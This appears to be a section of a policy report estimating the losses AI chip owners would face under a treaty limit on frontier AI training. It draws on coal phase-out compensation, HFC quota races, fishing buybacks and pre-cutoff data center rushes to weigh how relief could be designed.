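| Depreciated cost | $1,037 billion | $911 billion in working sites, $126 billion in unfinished ones | $1,037 billion |
| Share of capacity affected | 25% | 25% of working sites, all unfinished ones | 90% |
| Fraction of value lost | 40% | 20% in working sites, 60% in unfinished ones | 90% |
| Loss | $104 billion | $121 billion | $840 billion |

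For the whole world the losses would be about 1.4 times as large, or $146 billion, $171 billion and $1.2 trillion.

Capping construction adds only $17 billion to the total, but it shifts much of the loss from owners of working chips to owners of unfinished sites. Scarcity supports the rent on working chips, so their owners lose $46 billion, compared with $91 billion on the same sites without the cap. Owners of unfinished sites lose $76 billion because they may not be able to get chips. The calculation assumes that a fifth of 2026 spending went into unfinished sites. If the share were two-fifths, the total would be $190 billion.

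The formula also gives chip makers almost nothing, since they sell their chips to other companies. Nvidia sold $111.0 billion of computing hardware in the three quarters to October 2025, an annual rate of $148 billion. The 70% fall in sales in the earlier example of a frozen chip stock would cost it about $104 billion of revenue every year, as much as the one-time loss to all the cloud companies together in the first scenario. Compensation schemes don't normally cover lost future business like this, but it gives Nvidia as good a reason to fight the limit as any owner has.

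The harshest scenario costs eight times as much as the mildest, even though both stop frontier training. Most of the difference comes from closing data centers used for other work. A longer warning would cost the extra $736 billion.

### Which input matters most

Changing one input at a time in the mildest scenario shows where better information would help.

| Input | Low value | High value | Range of losses |
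|---|---|---|---|
| Share of capacity affected | 2.5% (final training runs only) | 50% (everything the five developers use) | $10 billion to $207 billion |
| Fraction of value lost | 10% | 80% | $26 billion to $207 billion |
| Useful life | 3 years | 8 years | $83 billion to $115 billion |
| Spending in 2026 | $600 billion | $800 billion | $95 billion to $113 billion |

The share of capacity affected matters most, and it depends largely on how the limit is written. Banning the research as well as the final training runs would displace about ten times as much computing as banning the final runs alone. If governments also kept the newest models off the approved list, the developers' inference chips would also need other uses, and the share could approach 50%.

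The narrow limit costs owners less partly because it stops less, so the lower cost doesn't mean it is the better bargain. But a government that plans to compensate owners should define the banned research before it argues about depreciation.

### Why the estimate is unstable

Epoch AI calls the lifetime of AI hardware "a matter of controversy". A chip can keep working for many years after newer chips have made it too expensive to run, so its useful life depends on how fast new chips improve. A limit that slowed the development of new chips would keep old ones competitive for longer. Owners would then be seeking compensation for a loss while their equipment held its value better than they had planned.

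Rental prices have changed a lot even with no limit in place. A one-year rental of an H100 cost about $3 an hour in 2023 and a little over $2 in 2024, according to Epoch AI, and a survey in August 2025 put longer contracts at $1.30. Then demand surged, and prices for AI chips rose by about 30% in early 2026. So an owner whose rent fell by 40% after a limit began couldn't easily show how much of the fall the limit had caused.

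Chips freed from training would also compete with chips that were never used for it. If the extra supply cut the value of the other 75% of capacity by 10%, its owners would lose $78 billion, and the total for the mildest scenario would rise from $104 billion to $182 billion. If a cap on construction instead raised the value of that capacity by 10%, its owners would gain $78 billion. Governments don't usually compensate companies for a fall in market prices. If values rose, they could tax the gain and use the revenue to help compensate the owners who lost money.

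Software improvements make prices still harder to predict. Epoch AI estimates that the amount of work AI agents could do on the world's chips grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing power of those chips grew 2.6-fold. Efficiency gains like that could lower rents after a limit unless demand grew as quickly.

Share prices are the least stable measure. Anthropic lost about $260 billion of market value between noon and the close of its first day of trading, two and a half times what all the largest cloud companies would lose in the mildest scenario. A compensation scheme based on share prices would also need to set a date from which to measure losses, and every claimant would want the day the price peaked.

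An agreement would be safer if it fixed the compensation formula and left the total open. Inspectors could record what each cluster was doing before the cutoff, and arbitrators could measure its actual income from permitted work a year later. Owners would wait longer for the full payment, but taxpayers wouldn't have to pay based on a bad forecast of rental prices.

The cost also depends on when the limit starts. If capital spending grew by another 70% in 2027, purchases from the three most recent years would have a depreciated cost of about $1.77 trillion at the start of 2028, and the mildest scenario would cost $177 billion instead of $104 billion. Epoch AI doubts that spending can keep growing this fast for long, because it already uses most of the cloud companies' operating profits.

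## Whether compensation bought consent to coal phase-outs

Even the mildest of those scenarios would cost the largest cloud companies about $104 billion. Before covering a loss that large, a government would want evidence that payment makes owners stop resisting. Most of the evidence comes from coal. Dozens of governments have promised to close their coal plants by a set date, and many have also promised to compensate those who would lose out.

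### What governments have promised

*Compensating affected parties necessary for rapid coal phase-out* (Nacke, Vinichenko and colleagues, 2024) found that 43 countries had dated pledges to end coal power and 24 had policies to compensate those who would lose out. Of those 24, only South Africa had no dated pledge. The paper estimates the planned compensation at $209 billion ($163 billion to $258 billion), just over half of which would come from abroad.

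"Compensation" is used broadly here, and most of the money isn't meant for the owners of coal plants. About $107 billion would go to the governments of Indonesia, Vietnam and South Africa, which hadn't yet decided how to divide it. It was clearer who would receive the rest.

| Recipient or purpose | Planned amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Regional development, nearly all through local authorities | $66 billion | 65% |
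| Coal mining and power companies | $23 billion | 23% |
| Renewable energy and other low-carbon infrastructure | $14 billion | 14% |
| Unemployment benefits and retraining for workers | $6 billion | 6% |

These published shares add up to about 108%, so they are approximate. Workers clearly get the least in direct payments, although some of the regional money may reach them later.

To compare countries, Nacke and colleagues estimated how much carbon dioxide each pledge would avoid by closing plants before their usual retirement age. Compensation averaged $37.50 per ton avoided, with a range of $29 to $46. At the average rate, closing a plant ten years early would cost about $1.1 billion if the plant emitted 3 million tons a year. The average is similar to recent EU carbon prices, which companies pay for each ton they emit.

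China and India have the world's two largest coal fleets but no date for ending coal power. The researchers calculated what similar compensation would cost if both countries closed their plants fast enough to meet the Paris Agreement's temperature targets.

| | Limiting warming to 2°C | Limiting warming to 1.5°C |
|---|---|---|
| China | $1.6 trillion (about $1 trillion to $4.8 trillion) | $2.2 trillion ($1.2 trillion to $5.3 trillion) |
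| India | $0.8 trillion ($0.5 trillion to $1.3 trillion) | $1 trillion ($0.5 trillion to $1.6 trillion) |

The yearly cost would roughly equal the $176 billion that rich countries gave in development aid in 2021. These figures apply an average from countries with about 16% of the world's coal capacity to two much larger countries, so they are a better guide to the scale of the problem than to the actual price.

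### Why the pattern doesn't show that payment worked

Jessica Jewell, one of the researchers, said the money had "made coal phaseout politically feasible", according to Down To Earth's *European study calculates cost of coal phase* (2024). The data fit her claim. Every country with both a large coal fleet and an ambitious pledge had a compensation policy. Across 39 countries, the emissions a pledge would avoid best predicted how much the government planned to pay, even after the researchers allowed for national wealth and the strength of the coal industry.

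But compensation could rise with ambition, as Nacke and colleagues found, even if the money changed nobody's mind. Closing a large, young fleet early causes bigger losses than closing a few old plants. If every government paid $40 for each ton of emissions avoided because it thought this was fair, and no coal company could have stopped the closures, more ambitious phase-outs would still come with more compensation.

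The study also covers only countries that have already pledged to phase out coal. It can't show how often a government offered money and the industry refused, because most countries where that happened would have no pledge. Twenty of the countries with pledges planned no compensation, although they had smaller coal fleets and little or no coal mining. Britain, which once got most of its electricity from coal, didn't pay owners to close their plants.

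Another problem is that nobody had yet committed about 39% of the $209 billion worldwide total. Donors had committed only $25 billion of the $107 billion counted for Indonesia, Vietnam and South Africa. The researchers reached the $107 billion figure by assuming that support would continue until Indonesia's and Vietnam's pledged end dates.

Individual countries offer better evidence, because they show what the owners received and what they gave up for it.

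### What Germany bought from its coal companies

In June 2018 the German government appointed a coal commission with members from industry, unions, environmental groups and the mining regions. In January 2019, 27 of its 28 voting members backed an end to coal power by 2038. Germany promised more than €40 billion to the regions, companies and workers affected.

The German government considered closing plants without payment but rejected this as a greater interference with the owners' property rights, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/2418* (2023). It also rejected a national minimum price for carbon, the method that had worked in Britain. Ministers thought a low price would act too slowly, while a high one could close many plants at once and threaten the power supply. So Germany paid partly for legal and practical reasons, not only to buy political support.

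Lignite, a soft brown coal, was the harder case. It is too bulky to ship far, so power plants burn it beside the mine. Two companies, RWE in the west and LEAG in the east, owned 90% of lignite capacity. Germany decided that an auction between two bidders wouldn't be competitive, and that it couldn't plan mine closures around an unpredictable result. It negotiated instead, and promised RWE €2.6 billion and LEAG €1.75 billion.

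Both companies gave up their right to sue over the closures, which is probably the clearest benefit Germany got for its money. In early 2021, when the German parliament approved the contract, RWE was taking the Netherlands to arbitration over a coal ban that came without compensation. Payment was an obvious difference between the two phase-outs, but not the only one, since RWE's Dutch plant was nearly new.

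EU law restricts subsidies to companies, so the European Commission also had to approve the payments. It opened an investigation in March 2021 and cleared RWE's payment in December 2023 and LEAG's in November 2025. To meet the Commission's concerns, the German parliament had to amend the contract less than two weeks before the LEAG decision (Leuschner 2025).

The Commission found that LEAG's plants were still profitable and that the company needed an incentive to close them. This supports the view that payment was necessary, but it isn't neutral evidence, because Germany could pay only if it persuaded the Commission of that view. Both the government and the companies therefore had a strong reason to argue for it.

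### Did Germany pay too much?

Nacke and colleagues note that critics have accused the German government of paying coal companies more than their plants were worth. RWE's case gives the charge some support, because in October 2022 the company agreed to leave coal in 2030 instead of 2038 for the same €2.6 billion in compensation. The government did let two RWE units run longer during that winter's energy crisis, but RWE probably wouldn't have given up as much as eight years of operation for no extra money if it had expected those years to be very profitable.

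The value for money of Germany's deal with RWE is hard to check. Germany estimated that the deal would avoid 51 million tons of carbon dioxide, which works out at about €51 a ton. But the estimate covered only some of RWE's plants, and Germany warned the European Commission that the deal's cost per ton couldn't be calculated.

According to RWE's *European Commission approves compensation for early phase-out of coal* (2023), RWE receives its compensation in instalments until 2030 and had already shut five power plant units. LEAG got stricter terms. Germany will first cover LEAG's fixed costs, such as restoring the mines and supporting employees, then use an agreed formula to calculate lost profits when each plant closes (PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission approves up to €1.75 billion German measure to support LEAG*). About €1.2 billion is fixed, and LEAG can get up to €550 million more only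 if it shows that its plants would have stayed profitable (Particle.news' *EU Clears Up to €1.75 Billion in German Aid to Leag* (2025)).

Under its terms, LEAG gets less compensation if carbon prices make lignite unprofitable by 2035, so taxpayers don't have to pay an amount based on a forecast made 17 years before the last closure. An AI agreement would work the same way if it fixed the compensation formula but left the total open, as suggested earlier.

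### The hard-coal auctions

Closures of hard coal plants were easier to auction because the plants had more owners and could import fuel by ship. From 2020, the Federal Network Agency, Germany's energy regulator, asked owners how much they would accept to stop burning coal. It ranked the bids by cost per ton of carbon dioxide avoided and paid each winner what it had asked, up to a ceiling.

| Auction | Capacity wanted | Capacity bought | Ceiling per megawatt | Winning bids per megawatt |
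|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | 4,000 MW | 4,788 MW | €165,000 | €66,259 on average |
| January 2021 | 1,500 MW | 1,514 MW | €155,000 | Between nothing and €59,000 |
| April 2021 | 2,481 MW | 2,133 MW | €155,000 | €102,799 on average |

The ceiling was due to fall to €89,000 by the last auction, and from 2027 the government could order the remaining plants to close without compensation, so owners could not get a better offer by waiting.

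The prices were low. One winner in the first auction was Moorburg, a 1,600-megawatt plant in Hamburg that had opened five years earlier and cost about €3 billion to build. The agency didn't publish individual bids, but at the average price Moorburg would have received about €106 million, less than 4% of its construction cost. Its owner, Vattenfall, can't have expected to make much money by keeping the plant open.

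Cheap gas, rising carbon prices and the threat of closure without compensation had all reduced what these plants were worth to their owners. The auctions revealed how little owners would accept, but not which of these pressures lowered that amount the most. Competition also affected the price. In the April 2021 auction, owners offered less capacity than the agency wanted, and the average price was more than 50% higher than in the first auction.

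Germany also let a new coal plant open, although its coal commission had recommended negotiating with owners to keep unopened plants from starting. Uniper opened Datteln 4, a hard-coal plant of about 1,100 megawatts, in May 2020. The government argued that stopping it would have required too much compensation and that closing older, dirtier plants was a better use of the money. Several former members of the commission said opening the plant broke the compromise they had agreed to.

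The Datteln 4 plant added back almost a quarter of the capacity that the first auction removed. A newer plant is more efficient but is also likely to run more hours a year than an old one near retirement. Germany had made it normal to pay owners to close their plants, which gave it a reason to leave its most expensive plant open.

### How Spanish mining towns voted

Owners can block a phase-out, and so can workers and their neighbors, by voting against it. Governments usually expect them to vote that way. Spain's agreement with its coal industry offers a rare chance to measure how they voted, because it covered some towns and not others shortly before an election.

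On October 24, 2018, after six weeks of talks, Spain's Socialist government agreed with mining companies and unions to close 28 coal mines by the end of 2019. It promised €250 million over nine years for about 1,700 workers and their towns. Miners over 48, or with 25 years of service, could retire early. Younger miners would get €10,000, plus 35 days' pay per year worked, and retraining. The towns would get money for new businesses and environmental restoration.

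*How to Get Coal Country to Vote for Climate Policy* (Bolet, Green and González-Eguino, 2023) compares the change in the Socialist vote share in 108 mining municipalities with the change in 416 others in the same three provinces, over five elections from 2008 to 2019. The difference between the two changes is the estimated effect of the agreement. If, for example, the Socialist share rose by 6 points in the mining towns and by 4.2 points elsewhere, 4.2 points would be attributed to whatever was helping the party everywhere and the other 1.8 to the agreement.

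The effect was 1.8 percentage points in the Socialists' favor, with a margin of error from about 0.5 to 3.1 points, so it is small but probably real. It is also surprising, because governments usually lose votes when local jobs disappear. Earlier research found that the governing party lost 1.6 points in Spanish towns where a company moved work abroad.

The money for individual miners doesn't seem to explain the result, because towns with a larger share of miners didn't swing further toward the Socialists. The swing was larger in Asturias, where more miners belong to unions, and the unions held local meetings to explain the deal. Bolet and colleagues conclude that union support helped persuade the wider community. That is plausible, but they had no union figures for individual towns, so they were comparing Asturias with two other provinces, which may differ from it in other ways.

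The Spanish government also offered money in every town where it closed a mine, so the study can measure only the combined effect of closures and spending. Union and business negotiators told the researchers that the payments were crucial to their support. But the mines depended on state subsidies, and the EU had already required uncompetitive mines that received subsidies to close by the end of 2018, so the companies were negotiating the terms of closures that would have happened anyway.

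Survey experiments can better separate the effect of compensation from the effect of the closures, because researchers can show people the same policy with and without compensation. In one, Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes (2020) found that Americans were more likely to support a package of climate policies if it included retraining for fossil fuel workers. In another, Gaikwad, Genovese and Tingley (2022) found that people in American and Indian coal regions preferred spending on the whole community to payments for the affected workers alone. Other research suggests that people are more likely to see compensation as a bribe when it is cash than when it is a shared benefit, such as a new public service.

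Surveys may overstate support for a policy because respondents haven't heard an industry's campaign against it. Bolet and colleagues make this point, which is a good reason to give the Spanish election more weight than surveys.

### Promises to poorer countries

Germany and Spain could pay from their own budgets. For countries that couldn't, rich governments set up Just Energy Transition Partnerships, which offer loans, grants and investment in return for moving away from coal. South Africa got the first in 2021, and Indonesia, Vietnam and Senegal followed. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Realizing the potential of Just Energy Transition Partnerships* put total pledges at more than $50 billion in March 2025.

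Much of the money has been slow to arrive. In South Africa, donors and development banks had pledged almost $14 billion, but only about $5.8 billion, or 41%, had been allocated to a specific project or program by May 2026, and even that money hadn't necessarily been spent (Molelekwa (2026), in *Unprepared projects hold back climate finance*). Germany had allocated all of its $2.68 billion, while Spain had allocated $3 million of its $2.28 billion. Neil Cole, who manages the overall program's financing, blames a shortage of projects ready for investment rather than of capital.

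Donors can also back out. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that President Trump withdrew American commitments to South Africa, Indonesia and Vietnam in March 2025. South Africa lost $56 million in grants and a potential $1 billion in commercial investment, according to the Mail & Guardian.

Indonesia was supposed to get the most, at $21.4 billion. According to Daley and Lawrie's *Why the world's most ambitious coal phase-out deal has failed*, only about $1.1 billion of public money had arrived by early 2025, and only 2.6% of the pledge was in grants. Most of the rest would be loans at commercial rates. In early 2026 an Indonesian minister put the figure at $3.5 billion, but that included money from a separate Asian program (VietnamPlus, *Indonesia disburses 3.5 billion USD from international funds for green economy projects*).

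No Indonesian coal plant has closed under the deal. Its flagship closure was to be Cirebon-1, a 660-megawatt plant in Java that opened in 2012 with a 30-year contract. The plant was supposed to close by 2035, seven years early, but the government dropped the plan in December 2025, saying the plant was too young and too clean to be a good candidate. A second, 1,000-megawatt plant had opened at the site in 2023, the year after the deal (Free Malaysia Today's *Indonesia’s coal plant closure U-turn sows energy transition doubts* (2026)).

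Money was probably the bigger obstacle. PLN, the state electricity company, said that closing Cirebon-1 early would cost it about $3.8 billion in penalties, according to Mongabay's *Indonesia backs away from coal exit test case* (2026). That is $5.8 million per megawatt, more than 70 times the average price in Germany's first hard-coal auction. PLN had reason to exaggerate, but much of the gap comes from its contracts, which often require it to pay power companies even for electricity it doesn't need. Closing a plant early therefore often means giving up guaranteed income, which German owners didn't have.

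Tata Mustasya of the Indonesian nonprofit SUSTAIN argues that the government should have made coal less profitable first. Indonesia passed a framework for a carbon tax in 2021 but has repeatedly delayed collecting it. A tax would have lowered the value of coal plants and therefore the price of closing them. Tata told Mongabay that Indonesia instead waited for foreign money while donors waited for Indonesia to contribute.

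Cirebon-1 shows that a large promise of money, mostly loans, was not enough to close a profitable plant with 17 years left on its contract. The case doesn't prove that compensation fails, because the plant's owners never received any.

### What carries over to AI

Bolet and colleagues think their result is most likely to apply where the industry is already weak, its companies and unions are organized enough to negotiate, and the government can afford the compensation. Close ties between the governing party and unions also help. AI companies can negotiate, but they aren't weak. Spanish mines depended on subsidies and the owner of Moorburg had little to lose, while AI developers expect their business to grow, so they would want a much higher price to stop frontier training than coal owners wanted to stop burning coal.

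Coal also had substitutes, since people could still get the same electricity from gas, wind or solar power after a plant closed. Existing AI models would provide only part of what customers and investors hope to get from the next ones.

The German lignite companies are a closer match for the AI industry. They were few and profitable, and Germany had to negotiate with them because it couldn't rely on competition. But Germany gave LEAG until 2038 to close its last plant. A frontier limit that took effect after 18 years would be useless, and without a long delay the owners would ask for more money. The EU's review of LEAG's payment took more than four and a half years, which is most of an AI chip's working life.

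Agora Energiewende, a German think tank, judges that retiring Southeast Asia's coal plants early isn't viable, because more than half of them are still young. Most AI chips are even younger, but they age so much faster than power plants that giving owners a few years' notice could replace much of the compensation, provided that they don't keep buying more chips. Long contracts are a bigger problem, because a developer that has promised to rent computing into the 2030s is in much the same position as PLN, Indonesia's state electricity company.

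Workers would matter less in an AI agreement than they did in coal phase-outs. A mining town can lose its main employer and has representatives who will fight for it, which helps explain why regional development gets the largest share of coal compensation. A finished data center needs few staff, and AI researchers can usually find well-paid work elsewhere. Governments would therefore have fewer voters to win over, though these would still include construction workers and residents of towns that rely on data centers for tax revenue. But governments would also lack a trusted union to explain the deal to its members and their neighbors, which helped in Spain. Most of the money would go straight to large companies, the kind of payment voters are most likely to see as a bribe.

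Coal compensation also gives a rough idea of how much governments are willing to spend. Nacke and colleagues found that no country planned to spend more than 0.1% of its GDP a year on it from its own budget. For the United States, that would be about $31 billion a year. At that rate, covering the $104 billion loss in the mildest AI scenario would take a little over three years. Covering the $840 billion loss from shutting all large clusters would take about 27 years, two decades longer than the chips would last.

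## Whether promised relief makes firms build more

If relief depends on what a company owns at a cutoff date, some AI companies will buy more chips before that date, and governments will have a larger industry to pay or exempt. A coal company can't do much to qualify for more compensation because a new power plant takes years to build, but an AI company can order more chips within days.

### What a chip gains by arriving early

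Kaplow's theory predicts that relief encourages investment, but the effect depends on the kind of relief. Suppose a chip costs $31,000, and a company expects a 25% chance of a limit that would confine the chip to permitted work. The company expects the chip to earn income with a present value of $32,000 without the limit, or $20,000 with it.

| Relief for chips bought before the cutoff | Chip's value if there is a limit | Average value when the company decides |
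|---|---|---|
| None | $20,000 | $29,000 |
| Full compensation | $32,000 | $32,000 |
| Exemption that lets the chip keep training frontier models | $60,000 | $39,000 |

Without relief, the company doesn't buy the chip. Compensation makes it just worth buying. The exemption has a much bigger effect, because an exempt chip would earn more when few others could lawfully do the same work (the $60,000 is invented). The company would pay up to $10,000 more for a chip arriving the day before the cutoff than for an identical one arriving the day after. If the chance of a limit rose to 50%, the difference would be $20,000, so the rush should be strongest when an agreement starts to look likely.

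How many extra chips companies could get depends on how much notice they have and how fast factories can expand. The sales trend described earlier implies about 50 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the end of 2026, with another 75 million sold in 2027. Suppose factories can't exceed that trend in the first six months of a rush, but can produce 10% more than the trend in the next six months and 25% more in the second year.

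| Notice before the cutoff | Chips sold anyway | Extra chips from the rush |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Three months | 13 million | 0 |
| One year | 75 million | 5 million |
| Two years | 260 million | 51 million |

With a year's notice, the protected stock would rise from 50 million chips to about 130 million, mostly through ordinary growth. Companies rushing to add chips before the cutoff would account for only 5 million of the increase. Announcing a future cutoff could therefore be very expensive even if no company tried to exploit it.

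### Chinese refrigerant makers and their quotas

In 2016 the Montreal Protocol's members adopted the Kigali Amendment, which phases down the heat-trapping coolants known as HFCs. China's cap depends on its average output and use from 2020 to 2022, plus an allowance for older chemicals. China later divided its production quota among companies according to what they had made in those three years. Companies had more than three years' warning that output in those years would probably be valuable.

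Suppose a company makes one extra ton in each of three baseline years and sells it at a loss of $500. This costs $1,500 and adds a ton to its yearly quota. If quotas push up prices enough for that ton to earn $2,000 a year for five years, the company gets back $10,000.

Chinese industry analysts described the baseline years as a fight for quota, in which companies expanded and sold at or below cost. Prices of HFC-32, the main coolant in Chinese home air conditioners, and other HFCs then rose steadily in 2024 and 2025, according to CHEAA, a Chinese appliance industry association. This pattern fits a race for quota, but we can't tell from it how much of the output companies made to gain quota. Demand for air conditioners was also growing, and the pandemic disrupted trade in all three baseline years.

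The Chinese government did try to stop the expansion. IGSD's *China Issues Policy to Control New Production Capacity for Selected HFCs* describes a ban on new or larger plants for five HFCs from January 1, 2022, exempting projects that already had environmental assessments. By then, two of the three baseline years were over, and existing plants could still raise their output in the third. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *China’s emissions of climate-harming refrigerants* criticizes China's cap for leaving room for emissions to grow. China doesn't have to cut HFC use by 10% until 2029, and its production quota for 2026 is 797,845 metric tons, almost 6,000 more than in 2025.

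An AI quota based on recent training would be even easier to inflate. A developer that uses 40% of its chips for training could double its baseline by raising that share to 80%, without buying more chips.

### Making a waste gas in order to destroy it

HFC-23 is an unwanted by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22. Under a UN program called the Clean Development Mechanism, factories in developing countries could earn carbon credits by destroying it. The program treated a ton of HFC-23 as equal to 11,700 tons of carbon dioxide, so destroying one ton earned 11,700 credits. If, for illustration, each credit sold for €10 and destruction cost €1 per credit, a factory would make a profit of €105,300 on each ton destroyed.

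If making a ton of refrigerant also produces 30 kilograms of HFC-23, that profit comes to about €3,160 per ton of refrigerant. A factory with production costs below that could make money without selling any refrigerant. Inside Climate News (2021) reported that producers, most of them in China, made too much refrigerant and ran their production as inefficiently as possible to get more waste gas. The European Union, the largest buyer of the credits, stopped accepting them in 2013, and their price collapsed. Global HFC-23 emissions soon exceeded their level before the program began.

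Russia provides a cleaner test because the rules changed while the factories stayed the same. *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects* (Schneider and Kollmuss, 2015) examines a similar program there, which covered HFC-23 and SF6, another potent greenhouse gas. Three projects began with safeguards that stopped them from earning more credits by producing more gas. In 2011 the operators removed the safeguards from their project documents and raised gas production to unprecedented levels, according to Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts*. The factories issued an estimated 28 to 33 million excess credits.

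These credits paid for each ton destroyed, so the closest equivalent for AI would be paying developers for each training run they cancel. Developers would probably claim to have been planning more runs than they really were. Paying for a verified loss of income from a known cluster is much harder to exploit.

### Fishing boats that owners expect to sell

Many governments have bought fishing boats from their owners to reduce overfishing. *Subsidies, buybacks, and sustainable fisheries* (Clark, Munro and Sumaila, 2005) uses an economic model to show how an expected buyback can do harm. Suppose a boat costs $1 million and would earn only $900,000 over its life. If its owner sees a 50% chance that the government will later pay $300,000 more than the boat is worth, the expected gain of $150,000 exceeds the $100,000 loss, and the boat becomes worth building.

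The government could try to prevent this by announcing that it won't buy any new boats, but owners have reason to doubt the announcement, because once too many new boats exist, buying them may again look like the best way to protect the fish. Economists call this a time consistency problem. Governments could instead give each owner a tradable share of the catch, which removes much of the reason to race for fish. Clark, Munro and colleagues conclude in *Buyback Subsidies, the Time Consistency Problem, and the ITQ Alternative* that these shares can't be relied on to solve the problem completely.

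Expecting help can also discourage owners from solving the problem themselves. In Norway, boat owners dropped a plan to finance their own buyback after learning that the government was prepared to contribute. In other fisheries, the prospect of a buyback encouraged some owners to keep permits they weren't using. Chip owners might keep obsolete chips plugged in until someone paid to remove them.

The gains from a buyback also disappear if owners replace the boats. *Buybacks in Fisheries*, from the commission that manages tuna fishing in the eastern Pacific (IATTC), warns that higher profits after a buyback can revive the incentive to overinvest. If governments bought chips while factories kept making them, higher profits would encourage the remaining owners to buy more. MIRI's draft treaty allows a production cap, which would prevent this.

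### Rushes in the AI industry

Arizona offered the best recent example of a rush in June 2026, when its governor signed a budget that froze new data center tax breaks for three years from July 1. Axios' *Two-week surge in data center tax break applications rivals 13-year total* (2026) found that developers submitted 113 applications between June 15 and June 30, compared with 123 in the nearly 13 years before that. If the state approves the same share as before, about 76 of the 113 will succeed.

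That doesn't mean Arizona will get 76 additional data centers. KJZZ's *Agency received flood of applications ahead of pause on Arizona data center* (2026) says most of the applications came from facilities that were already approved or expanding. An industry lobbyist told Axios that most of the others came from landowners without tenants or firm plans, and the governor's spokesperson said nobody would decide to build because of the freeze. Both had reason to play down the rush, but they are probably right that it won't lead to more construction, because two weeks is far too short to plan a data center. To get the tax break, an applicant still has to invest at least $25 million or $50 million, depending on the county, within five years.

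Arizona may have had to keep earlier tax breaks to get the freeze. The governor had wanted to abolish the program, but Kirwan (2026) reports that the Republican leader of the state senate saw protecting incentives already granted as critical to the deal.

Seattle's city council adopted a year-long moratorium on large data centers on June 9. At least four days earlier, Digital Realty, which rents data center space to other companies, had filed plans for a six-story building, according to *Digital Realty Plans New Data Center in Seattle, Washington* (Oladimeji, 2026). The company says the building won't be an AI data center. That project and a nine-story one could both go ahead because they had entered the permitting process in time, according to *Seattle’s Historic Moratorium Didn’t Stop This Data Center* (Krieg, 2026). Together they would add nearly 100 megawatts of peak demand to a city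 that uses 1,100 megawatts on average. The companies must have begun designing the buildings well before the vote, so the moratorium may have affected the timing of their filings more than their building plans.

New York gave developers less opportunity to rush in applications. On July 14 its governor paused state environmental permits for data centers of 50 megawatts or more, and the order took effect immediately (Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting*, 2026). The state also stopped reviewing incomplete applications, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026), so filing one in a hurry wouldn't have secured a review. New York had four very large data centers in operation and 39 more awaiting permits (Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale*),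 so an order that spared every pending application could have allowed the number to grow tenfold.

Strict cutoffs are harder to enact, though. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium before New York acted, but the governor vetoed it because it didn't exempt one project with strong local support, according to Tom's Hardware's *New York enacts one-year data center ban*.

Chinese companies have rushed to buy the chips themselves. The press reported in August 2023 that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia chips, including $4 billion for delivery in 2024. The United States banned exports of those models that October, before the 2024 deliveries were due. In 2024, Huawei, Baidu and others stocked up on high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, before the United States restricted it in December. The export controls offered no compensation, but companies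 could keep whatever had already arrived. Ordering chips early wasn't enough, because the rule depended on when they left for China.

### Cutoffs that companies can't beat

A company can't qualify for more compensation by rushing to install chips if the cutoff date for installing them has already passed. The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund has refused to pay for converting factory capacity installed after certain dates.

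| Chemicals | Capacity must predate | When the date was settled |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs and other early targets | July 25, 1995 | July 1995 |
| HCFCs | September 21, 2007 | April 2010 |
| HFCs, countries with 2020–2022 baselines | January 1, 2020 | October 2016 |
| HFCs, countries with 2024–2026 baselines | January 1, 2024 | October 2016 |

The Fund's committee was still discussing the HCFC cutoff in 2009. It then set the cutoff at the month in which the treaty's members had agreed to phase out HCFCs faster, so a company that had expanded in 2008 in the hope of a later date got nothing for the new capacity. For HFCs, the members instead announced two cutoff dates, one more than three years ahead and the other more than seven, which gave companies time to build with the Fund's money in mind.

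The Fund's history also gives companies some reason to doubt that a cutoff or a refusal is final. In 2007, members told the committee to change its rules on factories built after 1995, and HCFC capacity that the earlier date had ruled out then became eligible. UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund* (2025) shows that companies that switched to HFCs with the Fund's help can now claim again for giving up HFCs, which is fair because they did what the Fund had asked.

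It is hard to tell how many factories these cutoffs prevented. A funding cutoff removes only one reason to build, and China's production of HCFCs kept growing after 1995 because customers wanted them.

Averaging a baseline over several years makes inflating it less profitable, but may not stop companies from doing it. In the HFC example, an extra ton in a single baseline year cost $500 and would have earned $10,000 if that year alone had counted. It would have earned $3,333 with a three-year average and $1,000 with a ten-year average, which is still twice what it cost. A long average also suits AI badly because the industry has grown so fast. Most of today's chips and some of today's developers didn't exist three years ago.

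Governments can also choose whether to pay for capacity or output. Paying for capacity is safer if the cutoff is near, because a company can raise its output within days but takes longer to add capacity. The Fund's rules allow payment for the profit HFC makers lose when they close a plant. This rewards a company for running the plant harder before it closes, unless assessors use figures from earlier years. But paying for capacity encourages owners to build extra fishing boats, so capacity payments also need a cutoff date that has already passed.

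The HFC-23 credits combined several of these protections. The UN program accepted only factories that had operated for at least three years between 2000 and 2004, which removed the incentive to build new ones for the credits. It also capped how much waste gas could earn credits. Existing factories could still profit by producing waste gas up to the cap. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, proposed replacing the cap with an ambitious emissions benchmark, which, if strict enough, would prevent wasteful factories from profiting from their extra gas.

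All of these rules require governments to know who owned what on the chosen date. A register of AI chips would help, and governments could start one before deciding whether to offer relief. Owners might then exaggerate their holdings or backdate purchases, but inspectors could compare their declarations with the sales records of the few manufacturers. If Anyone Builds It points out that TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors and that two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory.

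The main drawback of a cutoff date in the past is that it leaves out recent buyers. If sales follow the trend used above, a cutoff at the end of 2025 would exclude 60% of the chips sold by the end of 2026, and the owners of those chips would have a strong reason to oppose the limit. A reasonable compromise would be to set the cutoff at the day governments publicly open negotiations, provided they announce that day that later purchases won't qualify. Companies that expected the negotiations could still rush to buy chips beforehand, but they would have to guess the date.

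### If chips are already sold out

When factories are selling every chip they can make, a rush to buy chips raises their price in the short run but can't add much to output. If each of the 13 million chips sold in the first quarter of 2027 carried an exemption worth $10,000 to its buyer, chip makers could collect up to $130 billion extra. Existing contracts that fix prices would reduce this amount, but much of the relief meant for chip owners could still go to Nvidia.

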